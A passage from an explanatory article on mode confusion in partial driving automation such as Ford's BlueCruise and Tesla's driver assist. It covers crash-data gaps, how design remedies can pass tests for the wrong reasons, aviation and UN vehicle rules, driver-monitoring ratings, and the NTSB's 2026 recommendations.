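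Crash data are much less suitable. The NTSB found that the Ford's main BlueCruise module had not recorded the San Antonio crash, and that in Philadelphia it had saved only the last two seconds before impact. US rules don't require crash recorders to store whether partial automation was on. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, and the NTSB expects this to cover partial automation in practice.

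The public also can't see some of what companies do record. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had the crash narratives and software versions blacked out in the public reports, so outsiders can't tell whether a software change came before or after a crash.

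Even a good comparison of crash rates may not show whether confusion has changed. A 2024 IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars, cited by the NTSB, found that partial automation did not reduce crashes beyond what crash-avoidance features achieved. Confusion could have caused some crashes while the automation prevented others, and the overall crash rate would not separate the two effects.

### When a remedy passes for the wrong reason

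Drivers may recite the rule but fail to use it, as three of Sarter and Woods's pilots did with the autothrottle. If drivers do well on the questions but badly on the bend, they have learned an answer from the remedy, but it hasn't changed what they do.

An alarm that works in the laboratory may also fail on the road. Participants in a half-hour test know somebody is studying them, and they may hear the alarm only once, when it is correct. An owner may hear it every day, mostly when nothing is wrong. The six-week follow-up can detect this failure only if participants have experienced the alarm's real rate of false warnings in the meantime.

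The remedy may replace one confusion with another. For example, if a firm turn of the wheel now switches off speed control as well as automatic steering, the driver may not expect the car to slow down. Designers can rerun the state-machine check to find new mismatches like this, then test drivers in those situations too.

Silent compensation is the easiest way for a design to pass the test while drivers are still confused, because the car corrects the mistakes that would have revealed their false belief. The test therefore needs a bend where the lane markings have worn away and the car can't make those corrections. Designers who have chosen silent compensation may accept some failures there, but they should know how many to expect.

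### What the rules and ratings require

The US rule on airliner flight guidance systems, section 25.1329, and its European counterpart require designs that minimise crew errors and confusion about how the system behaves. The aircraft must show the current mode, any mode armed to start later, and changes the system makes by itself. The position of a switch doesn't count as an indication. The rules also prohibit an autopilot from creating a hazard when a pilot pushes against it, as one did at Nagoya.

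Section 25.1302, which the US adopted in 2013 after Europe did, covers crew error more broadly. Equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and allow the crew to intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage the errors they are likely to make.

These requirements are sensible, but neither rule sets a maximum rate of confusion, so the manufacturer and the regulator have to agree on what evidence is enough. A label such as VNAV ALT would seem to meet the requirement to show the mode, although many pilots in the 747 experiment looked at it without acting. Section 25.1302 also assumes a trained crew, but training doesn't guarantee that pilots will remember a rare exception.

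For cars, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets approval requirements for driver control assistance systems, including partial automation. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts international vehicle rules, but the US does not apply those rules. The regulation has been in force since September 2024 and requires carmakers to keep drivers engaged and to guard against mode confusion and overreliance. It covers validation and monitoring after approval but, like the aircraft rules, doesn't limit how many drivers may be confused.

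Two proposals from April 2026 would change it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes stricter monitoring of driver disengagement and the use of in-service data to validate systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would allow cars not to prompt drivers to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. A driver whose hands are off the wheel can't feel when the system stops steering, so a carmaker that drops the prompt should repeat, with hands off, any test it ran with hands on.

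Outsiders may not be able to check the evidence behind an approval. The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under the regulation in April 2026, and Popa reports that the Dutch regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

Safety ratings are more specific, but they mostly test whether the car can tell that its driver isn't paying attention. According to the NTSB, Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, requires the following for its top ratings:

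- The car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds.
- It must detect repeated short glances that add up to 10 seconds away from the road within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count.
- It must detect phone use, including a phone held at the top of the steering wheel.

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. A monitor that met this standard might have warned him sooner or more often, depending on whether he ever looked at the road for two full seconds.

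The IIHS checks how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, and whether a weight attached to the wheel registers as a hand. It also marks down lane centring that discourages drivers from steering, and this criterion comes closest to the problem in the three-state car. Still, a car could score well in both programmes while its driver watches the road and wrongly believes the car is steering.

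### The NTSB's 2026 recommendations

After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB made six new recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days of its letters of 14 April 2026. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do. It asked NHTSA to require three things in new cars with partial automation:

- automatic notification of the manufacturer after a reportable crash;
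- recordings of when the automation was available, when it was on or refused to start, and what alerts the driver received;
- driver monitors that add up short glances and can tell a phone from the road.

It asked Ford to improve its monitors in the same way, to require automatic emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and to limit speeding.

The recordings would help research on mode confusion the most, because investigators could compare the car's mode with what the car had indicated to the driver. But none of the six recommendations calls for testing whether drivers know which mode is active or what that mode does.

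In initial responses reported by David Shepardson of Reuters, Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers had been impaired by alcohol. NHTSA said it would review them and noted that it had three open investigations into BlueCruise. Neither appears to have published a formal reply since.

In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until 2031, instead of 2029, to meet a braking standard that the NTSB said addresses crashes like these (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The standard requires cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least to brake for one at up to 90 mph, including at night. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph, as in San Antonio, could hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance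 needed to stop from 62 mph. NHTSA said that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light, so drivers who expect their cars to stop for a stationary vehicle on a dark motorway may be wrong for some years yet.
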